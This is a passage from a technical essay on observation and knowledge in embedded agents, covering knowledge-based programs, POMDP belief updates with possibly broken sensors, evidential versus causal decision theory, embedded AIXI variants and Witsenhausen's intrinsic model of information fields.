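- Suppose the robot halts at readings of 3, 4 or 5. At position 4 the sensor must give one of these, so the robot never gets past position 4. A reading of 4 then means that it is at 3 or 4, and a reading of 5 means that it is at 4. The robot knows that it is in the region, so the program requires it to halt.

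Fagin and colleagues show that only these two policies implement the program. A robot that halts only at 3 may never get that reading and roll on for ever, while a robot following the other policy always stops in the region. The sensor, the track and the program are the same in both cases, so what the robot knows when it reads 4 depends on what it does at that reading.

Giving the robot a clock removes the ambiguity. For example, if the sensor reads 4 at time 3, the robot is at position 3 or beyond, but it can't have moved more than three steps, so it must be at position 3. The program now has a single implementation, and it does stop the robot in the region. Fagin and colleagues prove more generally that if every agent always knows the time, and the program tests only for knowledge of the present, then under a mild technical condition the program has exactly one implementation. The proof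 builds the runs round by round. The histories up to now determine what each agent knows now, and that knowledge determines what it does next.

The difficulty about unchosen acts also arises here. Suppose a sender on a reliable line has one chance to send a bit, and would rather not send it needlessly. It might follow the rule "stay silent if you know that, if you stay silent, the receiver will get the bit; otherwise send". This rule contradicts itself if the inner "if" is a material conditional. If the sender sends, "I stay silent" is false, so the conditional is true and the rule requires silence. If it stays silent, the bit never arrives, so the conditional is false and the rule requires sending. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* discusses sender programs that no policy can implement, and adds counterfactual conditionals to the framework. A sender that knows "if I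 were to stay silent, the bit would not arrive" can send it without contradiction. But evaluating that conditional requires specifying what happens in runs that the sender's policy never produces.

### Knowledge without the power to act on it

The strength of this approach is that it needs only a set of possible runs and a way to separate what is inside the agent from what is outside. These determine what the agent knows, whether it is a person, a thermostat or a wire. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) recommend this "external, information-based notion" for designing and analysing complex systems, but stress that its properties depend on the assumptions made about the system.

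A drawback of this definition is that the agent may be unable to use its knowledge. It knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however long the calculation would take. Wolpert's scientist, for example, has an encrypted video of the forest. If the encryption key is the same in every possible world, and each encrypted file can have come from only one film, her file rules out every world in which the tree stayed up. She therefore knows that the tree fell, although she cannot say so when asked. Wolpert rejects partition knowledge as an account of observation partly because it does not require the knower to answer questions.

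An agent can know whether it is raining without being able to act one way in rain and another in sun. Suppose it is standing at a window beside an umbrella stand. Locking the stand reduces its policies from the four in the umbrella table to one, going out without an umbrella, but it still sees the rain and knows that it is raining. If the agent's act depends only on its local state, however, being able to act differently in rain and sun does ensure that it knows the weather. An agent that always carries its umbrella in rain and never in sun must have different local states in the two kinds of weather when it chooses, so it knows which it is.

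## How do partially observable decision processes define observation, and is the agent's own action evidence?

Few real agents can carry an umbrella whenever it rains and only then, because their sensors make mistakes. The usual model for such agents is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world.

### Belief from imperfect readings

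A POMDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of possible readings, which the literature calls observations. Three functions connect them:

- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ if the agent does a in state s.
- O(o | s, a) is the probability of the reading o when the action a has just brought the world to state s. This is the observation function.
- R(s, a) is the reward for doing a in state s.

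"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent sees the readings but never the state, so it keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each state. After it does a and reads o, its new belief in s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N,

where N is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum carries the old belief forward through the effects of the action, and the factor O then favours the states in which the reading was likely. If the model is right, the belief contains everything in the agent's past that bears on future readings. The agent can therefore forget its history and choose its actions from the belief alone.

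Suppose rain and sun are equally likely, the weather doesn't change, and a sensor gives the correct weather 80% of the time. When the sensor reads "rain", the agent multiplies its belief in rain by 0.8 and its belief in sun by 0.2. This gives 0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. A second "rain" reading gives 0.64 and 0.04, so the belief in rain rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.941.

Under the partition definition of knowledge, this agent never learns that it is raining. Sun remains possible after any number of "rain" readings, so the agent's cell always contains both possibilities. The agent does know the sensor's reading and can base its choice on it. If the agent carries the umbrella exactly when a single reading is "rain", it will have it on 80% of rainy days and 20% of sunny ones.

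### A sensor that may be broken

The figure of 80% came from the modeller. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the sensor is permanently broken and reads "rain" or "sun" at random. The state must now include the condition of the sensor as well as the weather, which makes four states. After two "rain" readings, the agent's beliefs are as follows:

| State | Prior | Chance of two "rain" readings | Product | New belief |
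|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, sensor working | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.256 | 0.795 |
| Rain, sensor broken | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.078 |
| Sun, sensor working | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.016 | 0.050 |
| Sun, sensor broken | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.078 |

The belief in rain is now about 0.873 instead of 0.941. Part of the drop occurs because the sensor is now right only 74% of the time. Two readings with independent errors at that rate would give 0.890. The rest occurs because a broken sensor is broken for both readings, so the second is a weaker check on the first.

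The agent also learns about its sensor. Two readings that agree lower the probability that the sensor is broken from 0.2 to about 0.155, and two that disagree raise it to about 0.281.

A different fault would give different results. Suppose that the 20% chance is of a sensor stuck at "rain". The table shows the belief in rain after an unbroken series of "rain" readings under each of the three models:

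| Model of the sensor | 1 reading | 2 readings | 10 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works | 0.800 | 0.941 | over 0.999 |
| May be reading at random | 0.740 | 0.873 | 0.998 |
| May be stuck at "rain" | 0.700 | 0.754 | 0.588 |

In the last row, further "rain" readings eventually lower the agent's probability of rain. A working sensor is wrong one time in five, so it would rarely read "rain" ten times in a row, even in rain. After ten such readings, the agent thinks the sensor is about 82% likely to be stuck, and a stuck sensor's readings provide no evidence about the weather.

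The same readings thus support quite different beliefs, depending on the observation function. In a POMDP, the modeller specifies this function rather than deriving it. Even when the modeller includes the sensor in the state, as here, they must specify what a working sensor and a broken one would read. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to deriving it. It shows that an automaton running inside a simulated world, such as Conway's Game of Life, faces a POMDP when the part of the world that affects its internal state coincides with its inputs. The world's laws then determine what the automaton receives, but only after someone has decided which cells belong to the automaton.

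### States made of predictions

A predictive-state model depends less on assumptions about hidden states because it describes the agent's situation without them, using predictions of what would happen next. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) explain in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* that such a model is built from tests. Each test specifies a short series of future actions and readings, and its probability is how likely those readings would be if the agent took those actions. Two histories put the agent in the same predictive state if every test has the same probability after both.

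With the sensor that always works, one test is enough to replace the belief. If the agent's belief in rain is p, the probability that the next reading is "rain" is 0.2 + 0.6p. After two "rain" readings, the belief is 0.941 and this probability is about 0.765. A modeller could use the probability instead of the belief, without referring to the weather.

The sensor that may read at random requires tests longer than one reading. An agent that has taken no readings and an agent that has just read "rain" and then "sun" both give "rain" a probability of 0.5 on the next reading. But the agent with no readings gives a probability of 0.644 that the next two readings will agree, while the other gives 0.629, because it has more reason to think the sensor is broken.

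This approach resembles Hermann and Krener's definition of indistinguishable states in control theory. Its advantage is that every part of the model makes a difference to some possible reading, so the agent can check it. The drawback is that it describes only readings. If the sensor responded to damp in its own casing, and the damp behaved just as the rain does in the first model, the predictive states would be the same. Determining whether the agent observes rain still requires an account of how rain affects the sensor.

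### Three ways to sort the same histories

Predictive states need not be about the environment. Baltieri and colleagues use the same method to define three models, which differ in what they predict:

- The environment model predicts future readings for any sequence of actions that somebody might supply.
- The agent model predicts future actions for any sequence of readings.
- The joint model predicts the actions and readings that will occur when this agent interacts with this environment.

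Their main example has a hidden state with two values, like a coin under a cup. At each step the agent either resets the coin by tossing it again or holds it as it is. The agent then gets a reading of the coin that is wrong with a fixed probability below one half. The numbers below use an error probability of 0.2, as for the rain sensor.

In the environment model, the coin has infinitely many predictive states. After a reset and a reading of heads, the probability of heads is 0.8. If the agent holds and keeps reading heads, the probability rises to 0.941, then 0.985, and keeps rising without reaching 1. Each value gives a different prediction for the next reading if the agent holds again, so no two of these histories can share a state.

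Now connect the coin to a simple agent with three memory modes:

| Mode | What the agent does | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| α | Resets | β |
| β | Holds | γ after heads, α after tails |
| γ | Holds | α |

The agent model has three states, the modes α, β and γ, while the joint model has five. Mode α accounts for one of the five, because the agent is about to toss the coin and the side now showing doesn't affect anything that follows. Mode β accounts for two, with the probability of heads either 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the reading after the toss. Mode γ accounts for the other two, with the probability either 0.941, after two readings of heads, or 0.5, after tails and then heads. The agent never holds more than twice in a row, so the endless series of beliefs in the environment model never arises.

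The three models can disagree about whether two histories are the same, even over two or three steps:

| Two histories | Environment model | Agent model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, heads / Reset, tails | Different | Same | Different |
| Reset, heads, hold, tails / Reset, tails, hold, heads | Same | Different | Different |
| Reset, heads, hold, tails / Reset, heads, hold, heads, hold, heads | Different | Same | Same |

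In the second row, the coin is equally likely to be heads or tails after either history, but the agent resets after the first and holds after the second. In the third row, the probability of heads is 0.5 after one history and 0.985 after the other. This difference would matter to anyone who held the coin next, but the agent is about to reset it.

So the joint model is compact because it leaves out things the agent never does. This limits its use for planning. An engineer can't use it to decide whether the agent should hold a third time, because it contains no third hold. Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model, which gives ordinary predictions for actions the agent might take and a failure symbol for all others. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model, which in the example has five ordinary states and one for failure. They warn that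 a compact model learned from an agent's recorded behaviour may likewise describe only the agent and environment together, and not how the environment would respond to other behaviour.

### Updating on one's own action

In the joint model, the record includes the agent's actions as well as its readings. An agent that models itself this way could learn from both.

An ordinary POMDP agent doesn't treat its choice of action as evidence about the state before it acted. The action enters its belief update only through its effects. If the agent opens a window, its belief that the window is open goes up because opening a window makes it open.

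*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an embedded Bayesian agent, whose hypotheses are "universes" that assign probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as to its percepts (readings and rewards). The agent updates twice at each step. When it acts, it multiplies each universe's weight by the probability that universe assigned to the action, then rescales the weights. When the percept arrives, it does the same with the percept's probability. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about the environment alone and makes only the second update.

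One of the paper's examples has two universes, which can be pictured as two versions of a robot's firmware. Robots with version L turn left at a fork 90% of the time, and robots with version R do so 10% of the time. A robot thinks it is equally likely to have either version. It turns at a fork, then learns which way another robot with the same version turned at a different fork earlier that day.

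If the first robot turns left, the embedded agent multiplies its equal weights by 0.9 and 0.1, so its belief in version L rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that the other robot turned left is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The ordinary agent leaves its weights at 0.5 and predicts 0.5. The first robot's turn has no effect on the second's under either version, so the predictions differ only because the embedded agent treats the turn as evidence.

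0.82 is clearly the better prediction. A bystander who knew about the firmware and saw the first robot turn left would also get 0.82, and it would be odd for the robot to ignore information a bystander could use.

An ordinary agent can make the same predictions with only one hypothesis, an environment in which the other robot turns out to have gone left with probability 0.82 whenever this one goes left. It then behaves the same way as an embedded agent that picks the best action by its current beliefs. But the ordinary agent is certain of its hypothesis, so it has no reason to explore, whereas the embedded agent still has reason to find out which firmware it has.

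### When an action carries information

Bayes' rule shows when an agent can learn from its own action. Let h be everything the agent remembers and s a hidden fact that the action does not affect. Then

P(s | h, a) = P(s | h) · P(a | s, h) / P(a | h).

If the action is equally likely whatever the hidden fact s is, P(a | s, h) equals P(a | h), the two cancel, and the belief in s stays the same. This is why the ordinary POMDP agent loses nothing by ignoring its actions as evidence. It chooses from its remembered history, perhaps with a random element unrelated to the state, so its choice can't contain information about the state that the history lacks.

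This can fail in two common ways. The first is that the agent has forgotten information it once had. For example, a man who finds an umbrella in his hand on the train may infer that he saw a bad forecast at breakfast, even if he can't remember it. Similarly, the clerk who reverses the latest entry in the ledger can recover a forgotten entry from its reversal.

The second is that something the agent never observed influences its choice, as the firmware does. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the example of a person looking at cat pictures online. Looking at them is a way to procrastinate, but it may also be evidence that the air in the room is bad.

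*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a corresponding result for whole agents. An embedded agent that plans optimally behaves exactly like an ordinary one if its initial beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment, because its actions then give it evidence only about itself. The two agents can behave differently only when the embedded agent believes its policy is connected with what the environment is like.

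Such connections are common. AI systems may be copies of the same base model, animals share genes, and agents that face similar problems often find similar solutions. The paper also proves that the Solomonoff prior, a standard way of assigning initial probabilities, has these connections built in. This prior favours universes with short descriptions, and a universe in which two agents share a mechanism has a shorter description than one in which each has its own.

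### Joint AIXI

An agent that treats its own actions as evidence may also learn badly. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter study a variant of AIXI called joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI has hypotheses about how percepts depend on actions, while joint AIXI has hypotheses about the whole sequence of actions and percepts. A hypothesis in joint AIXI can therefore gain weight by predicting the actions well, even if it predicts the percepts poorly.

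Wyeth and Hutter's test case is an environment in which each percept repeats the action just taken. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, but they show that joint AIXI never learns it for some sequences of actions. On those sequences, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percept infinitely often falls short of 1 by more than a fixed amount.

The universal distribution that joint AIXI uses reserves some probability for the sequence stopping. Rescaling the predictions to remove this probability lets joint AIXI learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. It still updates on its actions after the rescaling, so updating on them can't be the whole cause of the failure. Whether rescaling also works for stochastic environments is an open problem.

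Second, no computer program can generate the sequences that cause the trouble. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had picked them, because joint AIXI's own choices are not computable either and so lie outside its hypotheses. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose a harmful sequence itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids the problem by constructing a wider set of hypotheses that includes universes containing the agent. The agent's predictions of both its own actions and its percepts then converge to the correct ones.

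### Evidence before the choice

The cases so far concern actions the agent has already taken, which Everitt and colleagues treat as evidence for all the embedded agents they consider. The dispute is about whether an action the agent is still considering should also count as evidence. For example, when the robot at the fork decides which way to go, should it treat a left turn as favorable evidence about the other robot?

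Evidential decision theory treats the agent's own action as evidence. It evaluates an action a using P(s | a), the probability the hidden fact s would have if the agent learned that it had done a. Causal decision theory uses P(s), on the grounds that an action shouldn't change the agent's beliefs about things the action doesn't affect.

Suppose the robot gets 100 points if the other robot turned left, and 10 points if it turns right itself:

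| Theory | Expected points for left | Expected points for right |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 82 | 18 + 10 = 28 |
| Causal | 50 | 50 + 10 = 60 |

The evidential robot turns left and the causal robot turns right. The other robot has already turned, so turning right earns the causal robot 10 extra points whichever way the other robot went.

The best-known case for the evidential side is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to also take a second box, which contains a thousand dollars. Evidential agents take only the closed box and usually get the million, while causal agents take both, because the contents are already fixed, and usually get only a thousand. Everitt and colleagues note that many philosophers still consider taking both boxes rational. In a 2009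 survey of 931 philosophers, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. Everitt and colleagues also argue that similar situations are common in ordinary life, because employers predict whether employees are trustworthy and parents predict what their children will do, usually better than chance.

In another case, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so a causal agent defects, and so does its copy. An evidential agent expects the copy to match its choice, so it cooperates and gets 2.

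Everitt and colleagues also give an example that counts against evidential decision theory. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. The agent is handed a kitten and would enjoy petting it, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should therefore leave the kitten alone, by the same reasoning that won the million dollars. This seems absurd, because leaving the kitten alone does nothing to cure or prevent the infection.

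The condition from Bayes' rule helps separate the cases. The parasite affects behaviour by creating a fondness for cats. If the agent can feel how fond it is, that feeling is already part of h. If it then decides by weighing costs and benefits, its choice may be equally likely with or without the parasite, and petting the kitten would give it no further evidence of infection. Statistics about other people don't settle whether the agent's own choice is evidence. The exact copy, however, goes through the same reasoning as the agent, so the agent's choice remains evidence about the copy's choice no matter how much the agent introspects first.

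The robots could be like either case. The figure of 0.9 applies if the firmware makes the robot turn left 90% of the time. If the robot instead calculates its best turn from the points on offer, it may turn the same way under both versions of the firmware. Its turn is then not evidence about which version it has, and is evidence about the other robot only if that robot made a similar calculation. This reply removes some of evidential decision theory's bad advice, but it doesn't answer the causal theorist, who objects that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, even when the other player is a copy.

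*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential approach for two reasons. The first is that it makes new forms of cooperation possible, which will persuade only those who already think that cooperating with a copy is rational. The second is convenience, since current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The paper also proves that an agent whose beliefs about itself and the world are connected predicts at least as well, on average, as one that treats the same beliefs as independent. But the average is weighted by the agent's own initial beliefs, and better prediction is a more direct argument for learning from past actions than for choosing an action because of what it would be evidence for.

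For decisions over several steps, Everitt and colleagues distinguish evidential agents that treat only their next action as evidence from those that treat their whole future policy as evidence. If a robot faces two forks and plans to go left at both, then before moving, the first kind of agent would assign version L a probability of 0.9, and the second kind would assign it 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988.

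In both versions, the agent must be somewhat unsure of what it will do, because P(s | a) is undefined if a has probability zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, even though the agent's actual policy is deterministic. The same difficulty arose in epistemic logic, where an agent that knew what it would do could no longer compare its options.

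The requirement keeps the comparison defined but doesn't make it reliable. As an embedded agent comes to predict itself correctly, taking the action it expects hardly shifts its beliefs, but an action it never takes would still be surprising and might shift them a great deal. The size and direction of that shift depend on the unlikely universes in which the agent does take the action, and the agent's experience never tests their predictions about what would happen next.

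## What if what an agent sees depends on what it does?

In a POMDP, the agent alternates between observing and acting, so what it sees can't depend on an action it hasn't chosen yet. Hans Witsenhausen's intrinsic model, introduced in 1971 for control systems with many decision makers, doesn't assume any order of events. A modeller can use it to describe an agent that sees its own choice before making it, and then check whether such an agent is possible.

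### Nature, actions and information fields

An agent in this model makes exactly one decision, so a person who makes several decisions counts as several agents. For example, *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (Buchholtzer and De Lara, 2025) describes an electricity producer that sets its prices at the start of the year and a consumer who decides every day how much electricity to use. Their model has 366 agents, one for the producer and 365 for the consumer.

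The state of nature, written ω, includes everything that isn't a decision. A configuration consists of a state of nature and one action for each agent, and the configuration space contains every such combination. In the umbrella world, nature is the weather and there is one agent, so the configurations are the four possible worlds *ur*, *us*, *nr* and *ns*.

Each agent has an information field, which is the collection of events on which its decision may depend. When there are finitely many configurations, a field amounts to a partition, and its events are unions of cells. An agent at the window has the cells {*ur*, *nr*} and {*us*, *ns*}, while an agent without a window has a single cell containing all four worlds. A policy assigns an action to every configuration and must be constant on each cell. The agent at the window therefore has all four policies in the umbrella table, and the agent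 without a window has only the first two.

This is the third sense of "observe", conditioning. The cells look like those of epistemic logic, but each cell here contains worlds in which the agent carries the umbrella and worlds in which it doesn't. The agent can compare its options because the configuration space includes the acts the agent will not perform.

### How to write "Alice sees Bob's move"

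Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, illustrate information fields with two agents. Alice plays top or bottom, Bob plays left or right, and nature has no role. The four configurations are TL, TR, BL and BR. The first two rows of the table are their examples, and the last two are cases that will cause trouble:

| Situation | Alice's cells | Bob's cells |
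|---|---|---|
| Neither sees anything | {TL, TR, BL, BR} | {TL, TR, BL, BR} |
| Alice sees Bob's move | {TL, BL}, {TR, BR} | {TL, TR, BL, BR} |
| Each sees the other's move | {TL, BL}, {TR, BR} | {TL, TR}, {BL, BR} |
| Alice sees her own move | {TL, TR}, {BL, BR} | {TL, TR, BL, BR} |

The table doesn't mention time, but the second row makes sense only if Bob moves first. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2020) contrasts this with the usual game tree, in which the order of moves comes first and the information comes second. To draw two simultaneous moves as a tree, one has to choose arbitrarily which player goes first. The first row of the table describes the same situation without putting either player first.

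We can add nature in the same way, for example as a coin toss. Suppose Bob sees how the coin lands, and Alice sees both the coin and Bob's move. There are now eight configurations. Bob has two cells of four configurations each, which gives him four policies, and Alice has four cells of two, which gives her sixteen.

A person remembers past information if the field of each later decision contains the fields of the earlier ones, and remembers past actions if the later fields also distinguish those actions. Someone who sees rain at eight and has forgotten it by nine counts as two agents, and only the first has the weather in its field.

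### When a model has no outcome, or several

Once every agent has a policy, each agent's action must be the one its policy gives for the resulting configuration:

u_a = λ_a(ω, u) for every agent a.

Here u_a is the action of agent a, λ_a is its policy, and u is the list of all agents' actions. The actions appear on both sides of the equations, so there may be no solution, one solution or several. A model is playable if the equations have exactly one solution for every choice of policies and every state of nature. Witsenhausen called this "solvability".

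A model fails this test if an agent sees its own action. Take an agent that sees whether it is carrying an umbrella before it decides whether to carry one, and leave out the weather. It has four policies:

| Policy | Outcomes that fit it |
|---|---|
| Always carry | It carries |
| Never carry | It doesn't carry |
| Carry if I carry | Either |
| Carry if I don't carry | None |

A model also fails if two agents see each other's moves. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a red or a blue coat after seeing the other's choice. If Alice copies Bob and Bob does the opposite of Alice, no pair of coats fits both policies. If both copy, two pairs fit, and the policies don't determine which one occurs.

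The requirement of one outcome for each policy applies even to such perverse policies, which real people rarely follow, because the field is supposed to contain the information an agent is free to use. An agent that can match Bob's coat can also avoid matching it. If some policies are impossible, the agent has less freedom than its field implies.

Physicists have the same two problems with time travel. In *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent*, Dourdent, Simonov and colleagues (2025) consider a laboratory that receives the opposite of the bit it is going to send. If the laboratory sends the bit it receives unchanged, no history is consistent. This is the grandfather paradox, in which an effect prevents its own cause. If it reverses the bit, two histories are consistent and nothing determines which one occurs. This is the bootstrap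 paradox, in which an effect is its own cause.

Playability also limits what the agent can see in the umbrella world where it rains exactly when the agent leaves its umbrella at home. Because the weather depends on the agent's decision, the modeller has to treat the sky as a second agent that sees the first one's move. If the first agent could also see the weather, the two would be in the same position as Alice and Bob with their coats, and "carry only in rain" would have no outcome. So in a playable model, the weather can't be in the agent's field when it decides about the umbrella, although the agent can infer the weather from its choice afterwards.

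### Two theorems about an agent's own choice

An agent has self-information when its decision can depend on that same decision. Witsenhausen pointed out, without proof, that no agent in a playable model has self-information. Heymann and colleagues prove this as follows.

Suppose a model is playable but Alice's field contains an event E that depends on her own action. Then there are two configurations, h and k, that differ only in what Alice does, and E holds in h but not in k. Let everyone else always do what they do in h, which is also what they do in k. Let Alice do what she does in h if E holds, and what she does in k if it doesn't. These policies are all allowed, since constant policies need no information and Alice's depends only on E. Both h and k fit these policies, because in each one Alice does what her policy prescribes. They also share the same state of nature, so that state has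 two outcomes under the same policies, which contradicts playability.

Swapping Alice's two actions gives a policy with no outcome, so self-information always produces both kinds of failure. A similar theorem holds for Cartesian frames.

The converse is false. When Alice and Bob see each other's coats, neither has self-information, yet the model isn't playable. The theorem also doesn't rule out indirect effects. If Carol can respond to Alice, and Alice can see something about what Carol does, then a change in Alice's policy might change what Alice sees.

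Heymann and colleagues prove that in a playable model, changing Alice's policy never changes what she observes in a given state of nature, as long as the other agents keep their policies. Suppose it did. Under one policy Alice sees X and does p, and under another she doesn't see X and does q. Now suppose her policy is to do q if she sees X and p if she doesn't. Playability allows only one outcome in which she does p and the others keep their policies, and in that outcome she sees X. Likewise, in the only outcome in which she does q, she doesn't see X. So if she sees X, she does q and therefore doesn't see X. If she doesn't see X, she does p and therefore sees it. This policy has no outcome, which contradicts playability.

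What a person sees can therefore depend on their earlier decisions, but not on the one they are now making. If someone wakes a sleeper by asking "Are you asleep?", they can use the answer to decide whether to keep whispering, but not whether to ask in the first place.

The second theorem assumes that the other agents' policies stay the same when the agent's policy changes. It therefore doesn't cover an agent facing an exact copy of itself, because the copy's policy changes too, or an agent facing someone who has predicted its policy.

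### A game that cannot start

A model can meet the formal definition of "playable" and still be impossible to play. Witsenhausen gave an abstract example with three agents, which Heymann and colleagues retell as a story about clapping hands.

Alice, Bob and Carol sit around a circular table with their eyes closed. Bob is on Alice's left, Carol is on Bob's left, and Alice is on Carol's left. Each must reach either left with the left hand or right with the right hand. If two hands meet, the third player hears a clap. So Alice hears a clap exactly when Bob reaches left and Carol reaches right, and the same holds for the others in turn. There is never more than one clap, because each player uses only one hand. If all three reach the same way, there is no clap.

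Every player has four policies: always reach left, always reach right, reach left only if they hear a clap, and reach right only if they hear a clap. That makes 64 combinations, and each has exactly one outcome.

If at least one player always makes the same move, the outcome is easy to find. Suppose Alice always reaches right. Her hand can't meet Bob's, so Carol hears nothing, which determines her move. Alice's and Carol's moves then determine what Bob hears, and so what he does. If Alice always reaches left, her hand can't meet Carol's, so we can work out Bob's move first and then Carol's.

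That leaves the eight combinations in which everybody listens. The table gives four of them, and the rest follow by moving the players round the table:

| Reach left only on a clap | Reach right only on a clap | The only outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Carol | Nobody | All reach right; no clap |
| Bob, Carol | Alice | Alice and Carol reach left, Bob right; Carol hears a clap |
| Carol | Alice, Bob | Bob reaches left, Alice and Carol right; Alice hears a clap |
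| Nobody | Alice, Bob, Carol | All reach left; no clap |

Only Alice's policy changes between the first row and the second. She now reaches left, which causes a clap that Carol hears, so Carol switches hands. But Alice hears nothing in either row, as the second theorem requires. The same is true of Bob between the second and third rows, and of Carol between the third and fourth.

A mathematician can find the unique outcome by checking all eight configurations, but the players in the table cannot reach it by taking turns. Each player has to know whether the other two have clapped before moving, so none of them can go first.

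### Causality

Witsenhausen excluded such games with a stronger condition he called causality. A model is causal if we can assign each configuration an order of the agents so that who acts next, and what that agent sees, depend only on nature and the actions of earlier agents.

The order need not be the same in every configuration. Suppose Alice and Bob both see a coin toss that decides who goes first, and whoever goes second sees the other's move. Alice goes first in the configurations with heads and second in those with tails. The model is causal even though no fixed order works for all configurations.

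Every causal model is playable. Nature determines who acts first and what that agent sees, and the agent's policy then gives its action. Nature and this action determine who acts second and what that agent sees, and so on until everyone has acted. The clapping game isn't causal because every player's field depends on the other two players' actions, so none of them can act first.

An example of this kind needs at least three agents. If there are only two, and in some state of nature each can tell apart at least two of the other's actions, then one can copy while the other does the opposite, and the model isn't playable. So in a playable two-agent model, every state of nature has at least one agent who sees nothing of the other's move and can go first.

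Dourdent and colleagues report the same threshold for process functions, which are rules that determine what each of several laboratories receives from what the others send. A process function must allow exactly one consistent history whatever the laboratories do with their messages, a condition with the same form as playability. Such a rule always fits some order of events when there are two laboratories, but it may not when there are three. The standard example with three, the Lugano process, has the same formulas as the clapping game once two of the players swap names. Dourdent and colleagues study these rules to learn whether signals could loop back into their own past without paradox. Leitherer, Simonov and colleagues (2026), in *Bell scenarios encode classical non-causality*, show that process functions correspond exactly to the joint measurements produced by one rule for combining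 separate laboratories. The non-causal ones are those that a more restrictive rule leaves out. So the clapping game is a consistent pattern of communication, even though people at an ordinary table couldn't carry it out.

Control theorists have also studied cases between causality and playability. Andersland and Teneketzis, in *Information Structures, Causality, and Nonsequential Stochastic Control I*, derive results that include Witsenhausen's causality condition as a special case. They also show by example that in some control problems every sequential policy is suboptimal.

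### Fields instead of arrows

Statisticians often represent causes by arrows between variables, and use Judea Pearl's do-calculus to work out from observed data what an intervention would do. *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) replaces the arrows with information fields. Each variable becomes an agent, and its field determines what its value may depend on. An intervention is a change of field. For example, if doctors stop prescribing a drug according to symptoms and start assigning it by coin toss, the symptoms drop out of the drug's field and the coin enters it.

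With this change, Pearl's three rules reduce to a single condition. A field can also represent a dependence that holds only in some circumstances, such as Alice seeing Bob's message only when the network is up. An ordinary arrow from Bob to Alice would be there whether the network was up or down.

Fields also work when the causes form a loop. Heymann and colleagues take three variables that depend on one another as in the clapping game, add random noise, and let two outside variables each influence one of the three. Their condition implies that the outside variables are independent given all three. An exact calculation confirms this and shows that conditioning on only two of the three is not enough. When those two have the values 0 and 1, the probability that one outside variable equals 1 is either 0.1 or 0.474, depending on the other outside variable. An existing method for loops doesn't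 seem to detect the independence.

*Universal Decision Models* (Mahadevan, 2021) uses the intrinsic model as a common framework for causal models, Markov decision processes and games. One of its motivating cases is a swarm of honeybees choosing a new home, in which no bee knows in advance whether it should act first, last or at all. Buchholtzer and De Lara apply the model to programmes that encourage electricity customers to shift their consumption, including one in Thailand. They argue that studies of such programmes often overlook what each decision-maker knows when deciding. A modeller who uses the intrinsic model has to specify this in the fields.

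### Where the fields come from

The intrinsic model can show that an information structure is incoherent without using probabilities, beliefs or a clock. This is useful for embedded agents, whose actions may affect what they are trying to observe. But passing this test doesn't show that an agent has the information the model assigns to it. A model that puts the weather in the field of an agent without a window is still playable. Heymann and colleagues say that the fields in their causal models can come from "expert knowledge, assumptions and data analysis methods". Someone who wants to know whether a robot can see rain must still examine its sensors and memory before writing down its field.

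A field may also contain events that the agent couldn't use in practice, and the partition definition of knowledge has the same drawback. If the encrypted video puts "the tree fell" in the scientist's field, then "shout if the tree fell" is one of her policies, even though she has no way to follow it.

A further difficulty is that a configuration includes the agent's action but not the policy that produced it. Suppose a robot's firmware makes it always turn left in version L and always turn right in version R. If the firmware is the robot's policy, it isn't part of the world the model describes, and the robot is embedded only through its action. If the firmware is part of the state of nature instead, the robot's action depends on it, so the robot's information field must distinguish the two versions. The robot then observes which version it has, in Witsenhausen's sense, even if it couldn't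 say which one before it turned.

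## Can an agent observe itself, or the whole world that contains it?

Wolpert's test for whether an agent observes something is whether it can correctly answer questions about it. A robot that cannot say which firmware it has would fail this test for its own firmware. Wolpert uses the test to prove that no observer can correctly answer every question about a universe that contains it.

### Inference devices

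Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, starts with a set U of possible histories of the universe, each covering all of time. An inference device is a pair of functions on U:

- The setup function X gives the question the device considers, along with the state of any instruments it will use.
- The conclusion function Y gives its answer, which is "yes" in some histories and "no" in others.

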